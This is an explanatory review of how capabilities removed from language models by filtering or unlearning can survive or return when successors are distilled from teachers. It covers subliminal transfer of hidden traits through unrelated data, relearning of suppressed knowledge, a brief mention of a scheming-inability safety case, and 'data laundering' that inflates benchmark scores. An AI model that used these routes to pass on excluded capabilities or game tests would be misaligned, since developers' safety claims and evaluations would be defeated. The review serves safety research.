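# How capabilities excluded from one AI model return or stay out when it or other models train a successor

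## What it means to exclude a capability, and how one model trains the next

An *excluded capability* is knowledge or skill that a developer has deliberately tried to keep out of a large language model or remove from it, usually because someone could misuse it. Developers also train new models on the outputs of older ones, which is called *distillation*. The model that produces the outputs is the *teacher*, and the model that trains on them is the *student*. Distillation can work against exclusion because the teacher may have the capability that the developer wanted the student to lack.

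Suppose a developer strips medical text from the training data of model A, and tests show that A answers medical questions no better than chance. The developer then builds a successor, model B, and trains it partly on text or probabilities from model C to improve its writing and reasoning. C learned from an unfiltered corpus, but none of the material taken from it is about medicine. The tests on A do not show whether B has medical ability, because B has had a source of training that A never had. A poor score for B on the same questions would be evidence that it lacks the ability, though weaker evidence than one might expect. Much depends on which weights B started from (the numbers that training adjusts and that store whatever a model has learned), and on how much B can learn from C's outputs beyond their visible subject.

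### Filtering and unlearning

*Data filtering* removes text on a chosen subject from a model's data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for biology relevant to weapons. The first stage was a blocklist of key terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document containing two or more of those terms went to a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, which assessed the whole text. About 92% of documents did not reach the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus, which let them attribute differences between the models to the missing text.

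Filtering whole documents is coarse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filter single tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time. They note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short phrases in documents otherwise written in English. Their method either lets the model see the marked tokens without training it to predict them, or replaces them with a placeholder. Both teams report that filtering sharply reduced the capability they targeted.

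*Unlearning* is further training meant to take a capability out of a model that already has it. In its classical form the goal is precise: Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, describe a deletion algorithm whose output is close to retraining from scratch without the examples to forget. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous skill can seldom list every training example that fed it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, therefore work with two curated collections, a forget set that demonstrates the unwanted capability and a retain set that demonstrates what should stay. One standard method, gradient difference, minimises

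L = −L_forget + L_retain

where each term on the right is the model's prediction error on one of the two sets. Training pushes the error up on the forget set and holds it down on the retain set.

Researchers compare both approaches against an *oracle model*, a model trained from scratch on data from which the excluded subject was perfectly filtered. They can build one in a small experiment, but for a large commercial model it would take a second full training run and a filter that makes no mistakes. Model A in the example above only approximates an oracle, because real filters let some text on the subject through.

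### Suppression and removal

An unlearned model that scores badly on questions about the excluded subject may have had the capability suppressed or removed. *Suppression* stops a model from showing a capability. *Removal* leaves it no quicker to relearn the capability than a model that never had it. A low score isn't enough to distinguish the two, because it measures only the model's outputs on the prompts tested, and the unlearning may have worked for only one style of question. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite a case in which researchers recovered supposedly unlearned information by changing the format of the questions.

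Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The process U fully removes the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Someone who holds the unlearned weights would then have no better chance of naming the year than someone who does not. A question-and-answer score measures something much weaker, namely how readily the model states the year when a user asks.

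Nobody can measure mutual information directly in a large model, so researchers try to bring the capability back. A *relearning test* fine-tunes the model, or trains it a little further, on a small dataset about the excluded subject to see how fast the capability returns. A quick return suggests suppression. To interpret the speed, researchers need to compare it with that of a model that never had the knowledge, but Deeb and Roger note that the cost of pretraining makes such a model hard to obtain. They also warn that some methods work by making fine-tuning itself slow or difficult. A model treated this way could pass a relearning test while its weights still held the facts, so relearning speed is a usable but imperfect proxy for the strict definition.

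Their own test needs no oracle. They collected facts that are independent of one another, so that learning some doesn't help a model guess the rest, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Held-out answers that come back must have been in the weights all along. Across three unlearning methods, tested mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, provided unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, adjust internal features while the model runs and check whether the missing information reappears. They too conclude that measurements of output cannot verify deletion.

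### How a teacher's outputs train a student

In *hard-label distillation*, the student learns to predict each token of text the teacher has written, as it would with human text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that this needs no access to the teacher's probabilities. Anyone who can collect a model's answers can therefore do it. Training on *synthetic data*, meaning text written or rewritten by a model, has the same effect even if the developer doesn't think of it as distillation.

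In *soft-label distillation*, the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Soft targets come from earlier work on classifiers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explains why they are useful with the example of a BMW image. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". These ratios among wrong answers show how the model generalises, and a label that gives only the correct answer doesn't include them.

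The usual loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student:

D(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_v p_T(v) log [ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for v and p_S(v) is the student's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Song and Zheng show that minimising it is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities, because the two quantities differ only by the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student.

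An invented example shows what the probabilities add. The sentence to complete is "She carries tablets for her ...", and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher, unlike the student, has been trained on medical text.

| Next token | Teacher p_T | Student p_S | Term in the KL sum | Push from the sampled token "headache" | Push from the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| headache | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 |
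| angina | 0.09 | 0.01 | +0.198 | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| sprain | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.022 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.176. The last two columns show the target probability minus the student's probability for each token, which gives the direction and relative size of the change that one training step makes to the student's raw score. The teacher writes "headache" nine times in ten. Training on that word raises the student's score for "headache" and lowers its scores for "sprain" and "angina". Training on the soft label leaves "headache" unchanged and moves probability from "sprain" to "angina", which corrects the student's one medical error here. A medical filter would probably catch nothing in the teacher's sentence.

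Sampled text also carries this information. If the teacher completed the same sentence a hundred times, "angina" would appear about nine times, and the average push would equal the soft label's. But a given opening seldom recurs in an ordinary corpus, so text conveys the information only as a faint statistical tendency, while a soft label provides it at every position.

In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates a continuation and the teacher supplies probabilities at each position along it, so the student gets guidance on the mistakes it actually makes. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, had students continue the first 64 tokens of ordinary documents, so that the teacher influenced the student only through its next-token distributions. A developer who inspected the training text would find nothing written by the teacher. Their main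 on-policy runs used the reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions in the formula and penalises a student for giving probability to tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

Some implementations score only the token the student produced, using the logarithm of the ratio of teacher to student probability. If the student in the example writes "sprain", the score is log(0.01/0.09), or about −2.2, so training makes "sprain" less likely but does not direct the student toward "angina". Song and Zheng explain that the raw scores of the other tokens then rise in proportion to the probability the student already gives them, so a token at 0.01 gains very little. How much excluded knowledge a teacher can pass on may therefore depend on details of the loss that a public description of a model would probably leave out.

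Work on distillation has shown from the start that soft labels can teach a student about a subject absent from its training examples. Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits after removing every 3 from the transfer examples. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly. After the researchers raised the student's bias towards answering "3", it got 98.6% of them right. They chose that adjustment using test-set performance, which inflates the second figure. Even so, the student was trained without any 3s, so it learned about the digit from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

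### Inherited weights and learned outputs

A successor can be related to an earlier model in three ways. It may inherit the earlier model's weights, when a developer continues training a saved copy. It may start from random weights and learn from the earlier model's outputs, in which case it is a *fresh student*. Or it may inherit the weights and also learn from the outputs.

A model's weights can carry a capability that its outputs do not show. Lee and colleagues trained two student models to match the outputs of one oracle model. One student started from the weights of a model that had the unwanted capability, and the other started from random weights. Both matched the oracle almost perfectly, but the student with inherited weights relearned the capability faster. A developer who continues training from an unlearned model therefore has to account for any capability that was suppressed in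 it, even if the new training data is clean.

A student may also learn more from its teacher's outputs if the two models share an ancestor. In *subliminal learning*, a student acquires a teacher's trait or skill from data with no visible connection to it. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that most research on this effect uses teachers and students derived from the same base model.

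Real pipelines combine these routes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered the pretraining data and then trained a safety teacher from their own pretrained checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). They used on-policy distillation to combine that teacher with another trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. The safety teacher thus inherited the checkpoint's weights, and the distilled model learned from both teachers' outputs. The filter dealt mainly with personal data and sexual content, and the developers left detection tailored to individual harms for future work. The report does not test whether a dangerous capability came back.

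### Measuring how much comes across

The *fraction transferred* is the student's gain over its baseline divided by the teacher's lead over that baseline:

(student after distillation − student before) / (teacher − student before)

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity "distillation effectiveness". In a letter-counting test by Dubiński and colleagues, the base model scored 27.3%, the distilled student 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%. The student scored 32.5 points above the base model and the teacher 67.9 points above it, so the fraction transferred is about 48%.

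The fraction recovered depends on both the teacher and the student, and a stronger teacher does not always raise it. When Acikgoz and colleagues replaced an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 32-billion-parameter one, the fraction that the same student recovered on mathematics and science questions fell from 65.1% to 43.3%. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of distillation into very small models, cautions that the fraction can also mislead when teacher and student start with similar scores. Its student exceeded 100% on one measure. In another run by Acikgoz and colleagues, a student began 3.6 points below its teacher and ended 10.1 points below its own starting score, a fraction of about −280%. The raw scores therefore belong alongside the fraction.

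The fraction is also harder to interpret for an excluded capability. It is usually calculated from scores, which don't distinguish a suppressed capability from an absent one, so a student with a fraction of zero could still relearn the subject faster than an oracle would. A middling fraction also doesn't show whether the student can do harm, because that depends on the absolute level it has reached.

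### The inability argument

Developers want to know which capabilities a successor lacks partly because they may base a safety claim on that lack. An *inability argument* is a case that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to do the harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, phrase it as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". They distinguish it from arguments that safeguards would stop the system or that the system would behave well even if it were capable. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), early safety cases will probably rely on inability arguments, but will have to rely on them less as models cross dangerous capability thresholds.

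Tests of a finished model can support such a claim. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind reasoned that such harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation, and that evaluations indicated the model lacked at least one of them. A developer who has excluded a capability can also cite the training history as evidence that the model never learned the subject, but this evidence is weaker if the model learned from an unfiltered teacher.

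*Safety Cases* (2024), a general guide to arguments of this kind, says developers should check whether quick fine-tuning brings out a hidden capability and show that the system's inability will last as it learns or is modified. The guide lists unlearning as one way to control a system, together with continuous checks that the system has not reacquired the knowledge. Training a successor is a larger change than most modifications to a deployed model, so an argument about model A cannot be assumed to hold for model B.

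Dubiński and colleagues found that a student can pick up part of a teacher's skill from outputs unrelated to that skill, which suggests a way for an excluded capability to return. Lee and colleagues found that distilling an unlearned model into a fresh student makes the removal harder to undo. These findings seem to conflict, but the experiments differed in two ways. Dubiński's teachers displayed the skill when prompted, and their students came from the same base model as the teachers, whereas Lee's teachers had largely stopped showing the capability, and their students began from random weights. Comparing the experiments therefore cannot by itself show whether the teacher's visible skill or the shared starting weights explain the opposite results.

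## Mathematical accounts of knowledge carried by a teacher's outputs

Two mathematical arguments explain how a student can learn things that its training examples never mention. The first is that enough soft labels determine the teacher's whole function, including its answers to questions the student never saw, so a student can learn that function from any starting weights. The second is that when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, training it to match the teacher on almost any inputs moves it toward the teacher. Both arguments are exact only in simple settings, and researchers have tested them mostly on small networks.

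### Soft labels that determine the teacher

A simple teacher is a logistic classifier with two weights, 1 and −2. It multiplies each part of the input by its weight, adds the results to get a sum s, and gives the answer "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The student has the same form but not the teacher's weights.

| Input | Teacher's sum | Teacher's probability of "yes" | In the student's training data |
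|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.731 | yes |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 0.119 | yes |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0.269 | no |

The student can calculate the weights from the teacher's probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are log[p/(1 − p)], which is 1 for 0.731 and −2 for 0.119, so the weights must be 1 and −2. On the held-out input (1, 1), the student then predicts 0.269, as the teacher does, and answers "no".

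Now suppose the student sees only the teacher's likelier answer to each input, "yes" for (1, 0) and "no" for (0, 1). Weights of (1, −2) and (2, −1) both fit those answers, but on (1, 1) the first make "no" likelier, while the second give "yes" a probability of 0.731. If the student instead saw a hundred sampled answers to each of those two inputs, it could estimate the log-odds on (1, 1) with a standard error of about 0.4 and would nearly always get the answer right.

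This calculation is the same whether the teacher answers "no" to (1, 1) because it learned a rule or because it memorised an arbitrary fact. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) isolated memorisation by training teachers on random inputs with random labels, so that no rule connected one label to another. They gave each student the teacher's soft labels for a share ρ of the examples and tested it on the rest.

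For a logistic classifier with d weights that has to memorise n labels, let α = n/d. Two thresholds then matter:

α ≤ 2 (the teacher can memorise every label)

α ≥ 1/ρ (the student can identify the teacher's weights)

The limit of 2 comes from Cover's theorem, a classical result about how many random labels a linear classifier can fit, and applies when n and d are large. The other threshold comes from counting equations. The student has ρn soft labels and d unknown weights, so ρn must be at least d. The two-weight example meets this threshold exactly, with α = 3/2 and ρ = 2/3.

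With 1,600 weights and ρ = 0.8, the theoretical identifiability threshold is α = 1.25. Behrens and Zdeborová found that students got at least 99% of the held-out labels right from about α = 1.26. At that point the teacher had memorised some 2,000 random labels, and the student recovered about 400 that it had never seen. Below the threshold a student recovers only part of the teacher's weights, but at the larger values of α and ρ this was still enough for more than 55% accuracy, compared with 50% from guessing.

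More possible answers make recovery easier. A soft label over c classes supplies c numbers, so the student still needs only about d soft labels, while the number of random labels the teacher could memorise grew roughly in proportion to c/log c. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but nobody has shown that the same scaling applies to language models.

### Temperature and deleted labels

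Developers often divide a teacher's raw scores by a number τ, the *temperature*, before converting them to probabilities. On the inputs the student sees, the two-weight teacher gives "yes" probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.000000002 at τ = 0.1, and 0.512 and 0.475 at τ = 20. Perfect arithmetic could recover the weights from either pair, but gradient descent gets very little information about their size from the near-certain answers at τ = 0.1. Behrens and Zdeborová found that a high temperature leads the student to fit the teacher's function rather than only the correct class, as it does at a low temperature. An infinite temperature would make every label uniform and remove all the information.

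They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. The teacher's training data held 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums, and they stopped training it after it had memorised these but before it had learned the general rule. At τ = 10, students that saw a small part of the memorised sums did better on the rest of them than on sums the teacher had never seen. Students that saw enough of the memorised sums got all the rest right, but they did not learn to add, even with five times as much training as the teacher, and they scored as poorly as it did on new sums. Students trained at τ = 0.1 performed the same whichever teacher they had, and with enough data they learned the rule. Soft labels can therefore pass on a teacher's failure to generalise along with its memorised answers.

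Behrens and Zdeborová tested filtering in a network with one hidden layer and 100 classes. When they removed every example of one class from the student's training data, the student's accuracy on that class stayed high. Accuracy on the class dropped severely when they instead kept those examples but set the class's entry to zero in the soft labels of examples from all the other classes. The student had learned about the missing class from the soft labels of other examples, as in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with handwritten threes.

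Deleting just the smallest entry in each soft label hurt students that would otherwise have recovered the teacher completely. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that keeping only the teacher's few largest probabilities, a common practice, may block memorised information. Relying on this as a safeguard would be risky, because when Tang and colleagues kept only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, a preference for bears still passed to the student, most strongly with 5 to 30 tokens at each position. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not end it when teacher and student were the same model.

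The experiment closest to a real language model used GPT-2. The teacher memorised a random class, out of 1,000, for each of 6,000 sequences of three random numbers. Students that saw soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2% of the rest, compared with 0.1% for guessing. None recovered the teacher completely. The teacher and students had started from the same pretrained GPT-2, so the soft labels may not fully explain the students' accuracy.

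### Shared starting weights

Let θ0 be the weights from which both models start. Further training moves the teacher to θ0 + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change and ε is a small positive number. Write f(θ) for the model's outputs on all the transfer inputs, placed end to end in one vector, and J for the derivative of those outputs with respect to the weights at θ0. Then, approximately,

f(θ0 + εΔ) = f(θ0) + εJΔ

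The student takes one gradient step from θ0, with learning rate η, to reduce the squared error ½‖f(θ) − f(θ0 + εΔ)‖². The gradient at θ0 is −εJᵀJΔ, so the student's weights change by

ηεJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this change with Δ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

ηε ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ηε‖JΔ‖²

The inputs affect the size of a squared length but cannot make it negative, so the result holds for number lists and random noise as well as for medical questions. The squared length is zero only if, to this order of approximation, the teacher's further training left its outputs on the transfer inputs unchanged. For soft labels and KL divergence, the formula includes an added weighting that does not affect the sign. Training on text sampled from the teacher gives the same update on average, with added noise.

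A student can move toward its teacher's weights and still become less skilled. Suppose a model's skill is its first weight minus twice its second, and its output on the transfer input is the sum of the two. A teacher that raises only its first weight becomes more skilled, but a student matching the teacher's sum raises both weights equally and becomes less skilled. The guarantee extends to the skill if the teacher's change was a gradient step on that skill. Here, such a step would raise the teacher's first weight by one unit and lower its second by two. A student matching the smaller sum would lower both weights equally and become more skilled.

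In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) credit the one-step theory to Cloud and colleagues, who described subliminal learning in 2025. Kitkana and Arora point out that the theory does not cover the many steps of ordinary training. They tested whether the effect lasts over many steps, using a small classifier of handwritten digits with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to classify digits, and a student with the same starting weights learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the students correctly classified an average of 55.3% of real digits, compared with about 10% by chance.

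On 78% of steps, the gradient for matching the spare outputs pointed in a direction that also improved digit classification. The alignment was slight, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean identical directions). Kitkana and Arora then removed the component of the gradient that improved classification at every step. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the one-step mechanism causes the result in a small network trained for many steps. A milder countermeasure, which kept the student's spare outputs close to their original values early in training, left accuracy at 49.0%.

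### Different starting weights

If the student starts from other weights, φ0, then the two models have different derivatives, J_S for the student and J_T for the teacher. The inner product of the student's step with Δ becomes

η⟨J_SΔ, f(θ0) − f(φ0)⟩ + ηε⟨J_SΔ, J_TΔ⟩

The term on the left reflects how the models' outputs differed before the teacher learned anything new, and it does not shrink when ε does. The term on the right compares two different vectors, so it can have either sign. The guarantee therefore no longer holds. The individual weights of separately initialised networks also do not naturally correspond, so Δ may not describe the same skill in the student.

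Transfer is still possible without it. Both terms can happen to be positive, and two networks trained on similar data may respond to changes in similar ways. The student may also see enough soft labels to identify the teacher from any starting point. Tang and colleagues measured transfer of preferences between models with different starting weights.

The logistic example shows how the two arguments fit together. Training the student on the soft label for (1, 0) alone sets its first weight to 1 and leaves the second at its starting value. The student's answer on (1, 1) then depends on that starting value, and is right if the value is below −1. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights can therefore supply what the soft labels leave undetermined, provided the teacher has not moved far from those weights. If the student is also trained on the soft label for (0, 1), its starting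 weights no longer matter. Transfer data for a large model probably leaves a great deal undetermined, which would make shared ancestry important.

### Kernels, steering vectors and accidental structure

Several studies from 2026 try to explain subliminal learning in more detail. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, use *kernels*, which measure how much a training step on one input changes the model's output on another. They studied a network whose main body feeds two separate output layers, one for digits and one for "ghost" outputs that the teacher's training ignores. If the teacher takes a single gradient step on a digit and the student then takes a step to match the ghost outputs, the student's digit scores change by approximately

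−ηη_T M Mᵀ g

where η_T is the teacher's learning rate and g is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit scores. M is a kernel that links a digit image to the input used for distillation. A matrix of the form M Mᵀ can never reverse a direction, so the change does not work against the correct label. This is the shared-start result again, expressed in the outputs where the earlier derivation used the weights.

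The experiments fit the formula well. A student that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2% accuracy on digits, compared with 9.5% for one with different starting weights. Accuracy fell to 8.4%, the same as with no distillation, when the main body of the network was frozen, but was still 73.1% when both output layers were frozen. The formula also implies that inputs matter, because nothing transfers when the kernel is near zero. The student learned more from random noise than from real digit images. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a hidden preference for cats appeared in 90.8% of a student's answers when the teacher wrote number lists and 34.3% when it answered medical questions, compared with 3.2% without the biased teacher.

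A *steering vector* is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) computed one as the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" produces in a teacher's activations. When they removed this shift while the teacher wrote its number lists, students trained on those lists acquired almost none of the preference. Students acquired the preference when the researchers gave the teacher the vector instead of the instruction. Training had given the students a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the new behaviour.

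This account explains why some preferences pass to a student and others do not. In one model, the vectors for four of the 16 animals tested did not change the model's stated favourite, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Tang and colleagues also found that steerable preferences transferred better, but the link disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the teacher held the preference.

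Most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples, and why they need so many is a separate question. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering the teacher's vector from noisy, indirect measurements. In the notation above, a gradient step gives the student JᵀJΔ instead of Δ, which exaggerates directions that strongly affect the outputs and shrinks the others. Correcting for this distortion brought the recovered vector substantially closer to the teacher's.

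Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, ask whether the signal depends on meaning. A teacher that likes cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, or its number choices might shift through accidental connections in its weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a link based on meaning, but the change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. This supports the explanation based on accidental connections, which would also explain why shared starting weights help, since a student needs the same connections to decode the signal.

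Hadley and Gultepe's results partly conflict with the steering account. Their students imitated a steering vector when a vector had produced the teacher's preference, but not when an instruction had. Some of the conflict may arise because Hadley and Gultepe compared students with vectors built from questions about animals, while Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on data from an instructed teacher.

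### What the explanations imply for complex skills

Li and colleagues expect complex traits to pass easily between language models. In their formula, the number of independent signals that can pass is at most the number of outputs the student matches. A language model's vocabulary is larger than its internal width, so they argue that nothing gets lost. This argument treats the vocabulary layer as a random matrix, but a trained layer is not random. Their language-model experiments also test only a preference for cats. In one experiment, students that matched between two and five of the teacher's 3,584 internal dimensions still named cats in 50% to 63% of answers. A preference evidently needs very few dimensions, so its transfer is little evidence of whether a skill that needs many more would also transfer.

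The steering account suggests a tighter limit, because a single vector can make a model use an ability it already has but has little room for thousands of unrelated facts. If steering were the whole mechanism, apparently unrelated data could bring back a capability that unlearning had suppressed in the student, but could not teach a subject to a student that had never learned it. The letter-counting result from Dubiński and colleagues is compatible with this, because their student could already do the task to some extent before distillation. Digit classifiers are harder to explain this way, since a network with random weights has no digit-recognition ability for a vector to switch on. Blank and colleagues do not claim that steering vectors explain all subliminal learning.

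Hadley and Gultepe propose that accidental connections carry the signal. If so, there is no obvious reason why a skill could not pass this way, and no way to tell in advance how much of it would. Two related skills might leave quite different traces in the teacher's text.

The training method also matters, but the evidence on its role conflicts. Blank and colleagues found that preferences passed from teacher to student only with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and only with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the update to each weight. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) likewise reports that the effect disappears when training updates all the weights. Tang and colleagues nevertheless obtained it in a 160-million-parameter model by updating every weight with plain gradient descent. The one-step guarantee assumes plain gradient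 descent, and Adam's rescaling can in principle reverse the sign of the inner product.

None of these explanations predicts how large the effect will be in a large model. Even in Kitkana and Arora's small classifier, runs that differed only in their random seed reached accuracies between 26% and 76%. A developer with access to both models could calculate JΔ on the transfer data, but the result would describe only the first small training step, and training a successor takes many thousands.

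## Experiments on facts and test answers held only by the teacher

To find out whether excluded knowledge can return through a teacher, researchers need knowledge that the teacher has and that the student's own training data certainly lacked. A subject such as virology is hard to use because traces of it appear throughout a large corpus and nobody can list them all. The answers to a published test are much easier to control. Researchers can train a teacher on the test questions and correct answers, train a student on the teacher's responses to other material, and then give the student the test.

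Several of these experiments use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each. A model that knows none of the answers scores about 25%, so any student score clearly above that needs an explanation. Test answers are a simplified stand-in for an excluded capability, because they are mostly separate facts, nobody had tried to remove them from the student, and picking one of four options takes less knowledge than carrying out a task. A student that passes has received something from its teacher, but may be unable to use it for anything besides the test.

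### Science answers passed on through medical questions

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, introduced this design to show how a developer could inflate a benchmark score, on purpose or by accident. They trained teachers on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of the questions. They then trained students on one of two unrelated sets of multiple-choice questions, MedMCQA, which covers medicine, or RACE, which tests reading comprehension. The student's loss combined two sources of instruction:

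L = (1 − α) L_hard + α L_soft

L_hard is the student's error against the published answers to the medical or reading questions. L_soft measures how far the student's scores for the answer options are from the teacher's. At α = 1 the student learns only from the teacher, and at α = 0 only from the published answers.

The most striking result came from a two-layer version of BERT, a small language model from 2018. After training on either question set without a teacher, it scored 25.76% on GPQA Diamond, which is about what guessing would give. A teacher of the same design, trained on the test itself, scored 95.45%. A student that learned from this teacher's scores on 20,000 medical questions reached 73.94%, averaged over three runs. The fraction transferred is

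(73.94 − 25.76) / (95.45 − 25.76) = 48.18 / 69.69 ≈ 69%

BERT is several years older than GPQA, so its original training cannot have supplied the answers. The student must have learned them from the teacher's scores on the medical questions.

Other models passed on much less. The table gives scores on GPQA Diamond for each pair of teacher and student.

| Teacher | Student | Teacher's score (%) | Student after medical questions (%) | Student after reading questions (%) |
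|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 2 layers | 95.45 | 73.94 | 69.16 |
| BERT, 12 layers | BERT, 2 layers | 92.93 | 59.39 | 46.44 |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | GPT-2, 2 layers | 100 | 43.01 | 35.35 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | GPT-2, 12 layers | 100 | 50.34 | 41.07 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.2, 3B | 100 | 39.39 | 35.35 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.2, 1B | 100 | 35.85 | 32.32 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.2, 1B | 100 | 31.50 | 30.40 |

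The Llama models are the closest of these to the systems developers use today, and their students gained the least. Mansurov and colleagues give no score for an untouched Llama model, so nobody can calculate the fraction transferred. If the 3-billion-parameter model had started at 25%, its 39.39% would mean a fraction of 19%. It probably knew some science already, in which case the true fraction is lower. The missing baseline is a bigger problem on MMLU-Redux, a broader test of general knowledge, where the same student scored 47.48% and distillation could have either raised or lowered its score.

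Mansurov and colleagues suggest that BERT's architecture, which encodes a whole text at once, absorbs a teacher's hidden knowledge better than architectures that generate text word by word. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because other things changed with it. Even within the BERT experiments, the students of the two-layer teacher trained with a learning rate 50 times as high as those of the 12-layer teacher, so the gap between 73.94% and 59.39% could come from the training settings rather than the number of layers.

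### How little the student needs

The students needed little training signal from the teacher. When the loss gave the teacher's scores a weight of only a tenth (α = 0.1), the two-layer BERT student still reached 48.48% on GPQA using the squared difference between the models' raw scores, and 32.32% using KL divergence. The two measures are on different scales, so α = 0.1 does not give the teacher the same influence in each, but the gap suggests that the choice of loss affects how well exclusion works. At α = 1, cutting the medical questions from 20,000 to 500 lowered the student's score from 74.75% to 48.99%.

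Behrens and Zdeborová analysed how a teacher's soft labels can determine its weights, but these experiments had too few labels for that. With four scores per question, 20,000 questions supply 80,000 numbers, while a two-layer BERT has tens of millions of weights. Something else must have narrowed down what the student could learn. Shared starting weights are an obvious candidate, since teacher and student had the same design, but the experiments did not vary the starting weights.

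Mansurov and colleagues also replaced parts of the medical questions with nonsense, again using the two-layer BERT.

| Distillation material | Student's score on GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions, unchanged | 74.75 |
| Real questions, answer options of random characters | 56.57 |
| Real questions, all answer options identical | 50.00 |
| Questions and options of random characters | 48.99 |
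| Every question and option a string of the letter "a" | 28.65 |

They count the last result as above chance, but with 198 questions a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points, so 28.65% is consistent with no transfer. No transfer would be unsurprising, because a student that sees the same input every time can learn the teacher's response to only that input. The other results are far too high to come from guessing. A filter that screens the distillation material for scientific content would remove nothing from strings of random characters, yet the student trained on them answered about half the questions correctly.

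The content of the material still made some difference, as medical questions passed on more of what the teacher had learned than reading questions did for every pair of models in the first table. Mansurov and colleagues compared the questions with those in GPQA and found 47 closely matching pairs for MedMCQA and two for RACE. The matching questions alone cannot explain the students' scores, since a student trained on the same medical questions without the teacher stayed at chance. They may have given the teacher more chances to pass on what it had learned.

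### Five students in succession

A developer may train many models in sequence, each on the outputs of the one before. Mansurov and colleagues simulated this over five rounds, with each student teaching the next. Only the first teacher had trained on GPQA. All the models had two layers, and each result comes from a single run.

| Round | BERT, α = 1 (%) | BERT, α = 0.6 (%) | GPT-2, α = 1 (%) | GPT-2, α = 0.6 (%) |
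|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.75 | 70.71 | 39.90 | 42.93 |
| 2 | 73.23 | 65.66 | 40.40 | 40.40 |
| 3 | 73.23 | 63.64 | 40.40 | 40.40 |
| 4 | 70.71 | 57.07 | 38.89 | 37.88 |
| 5 | 72.22 | 54.04 | 36.87 | 37.88 |

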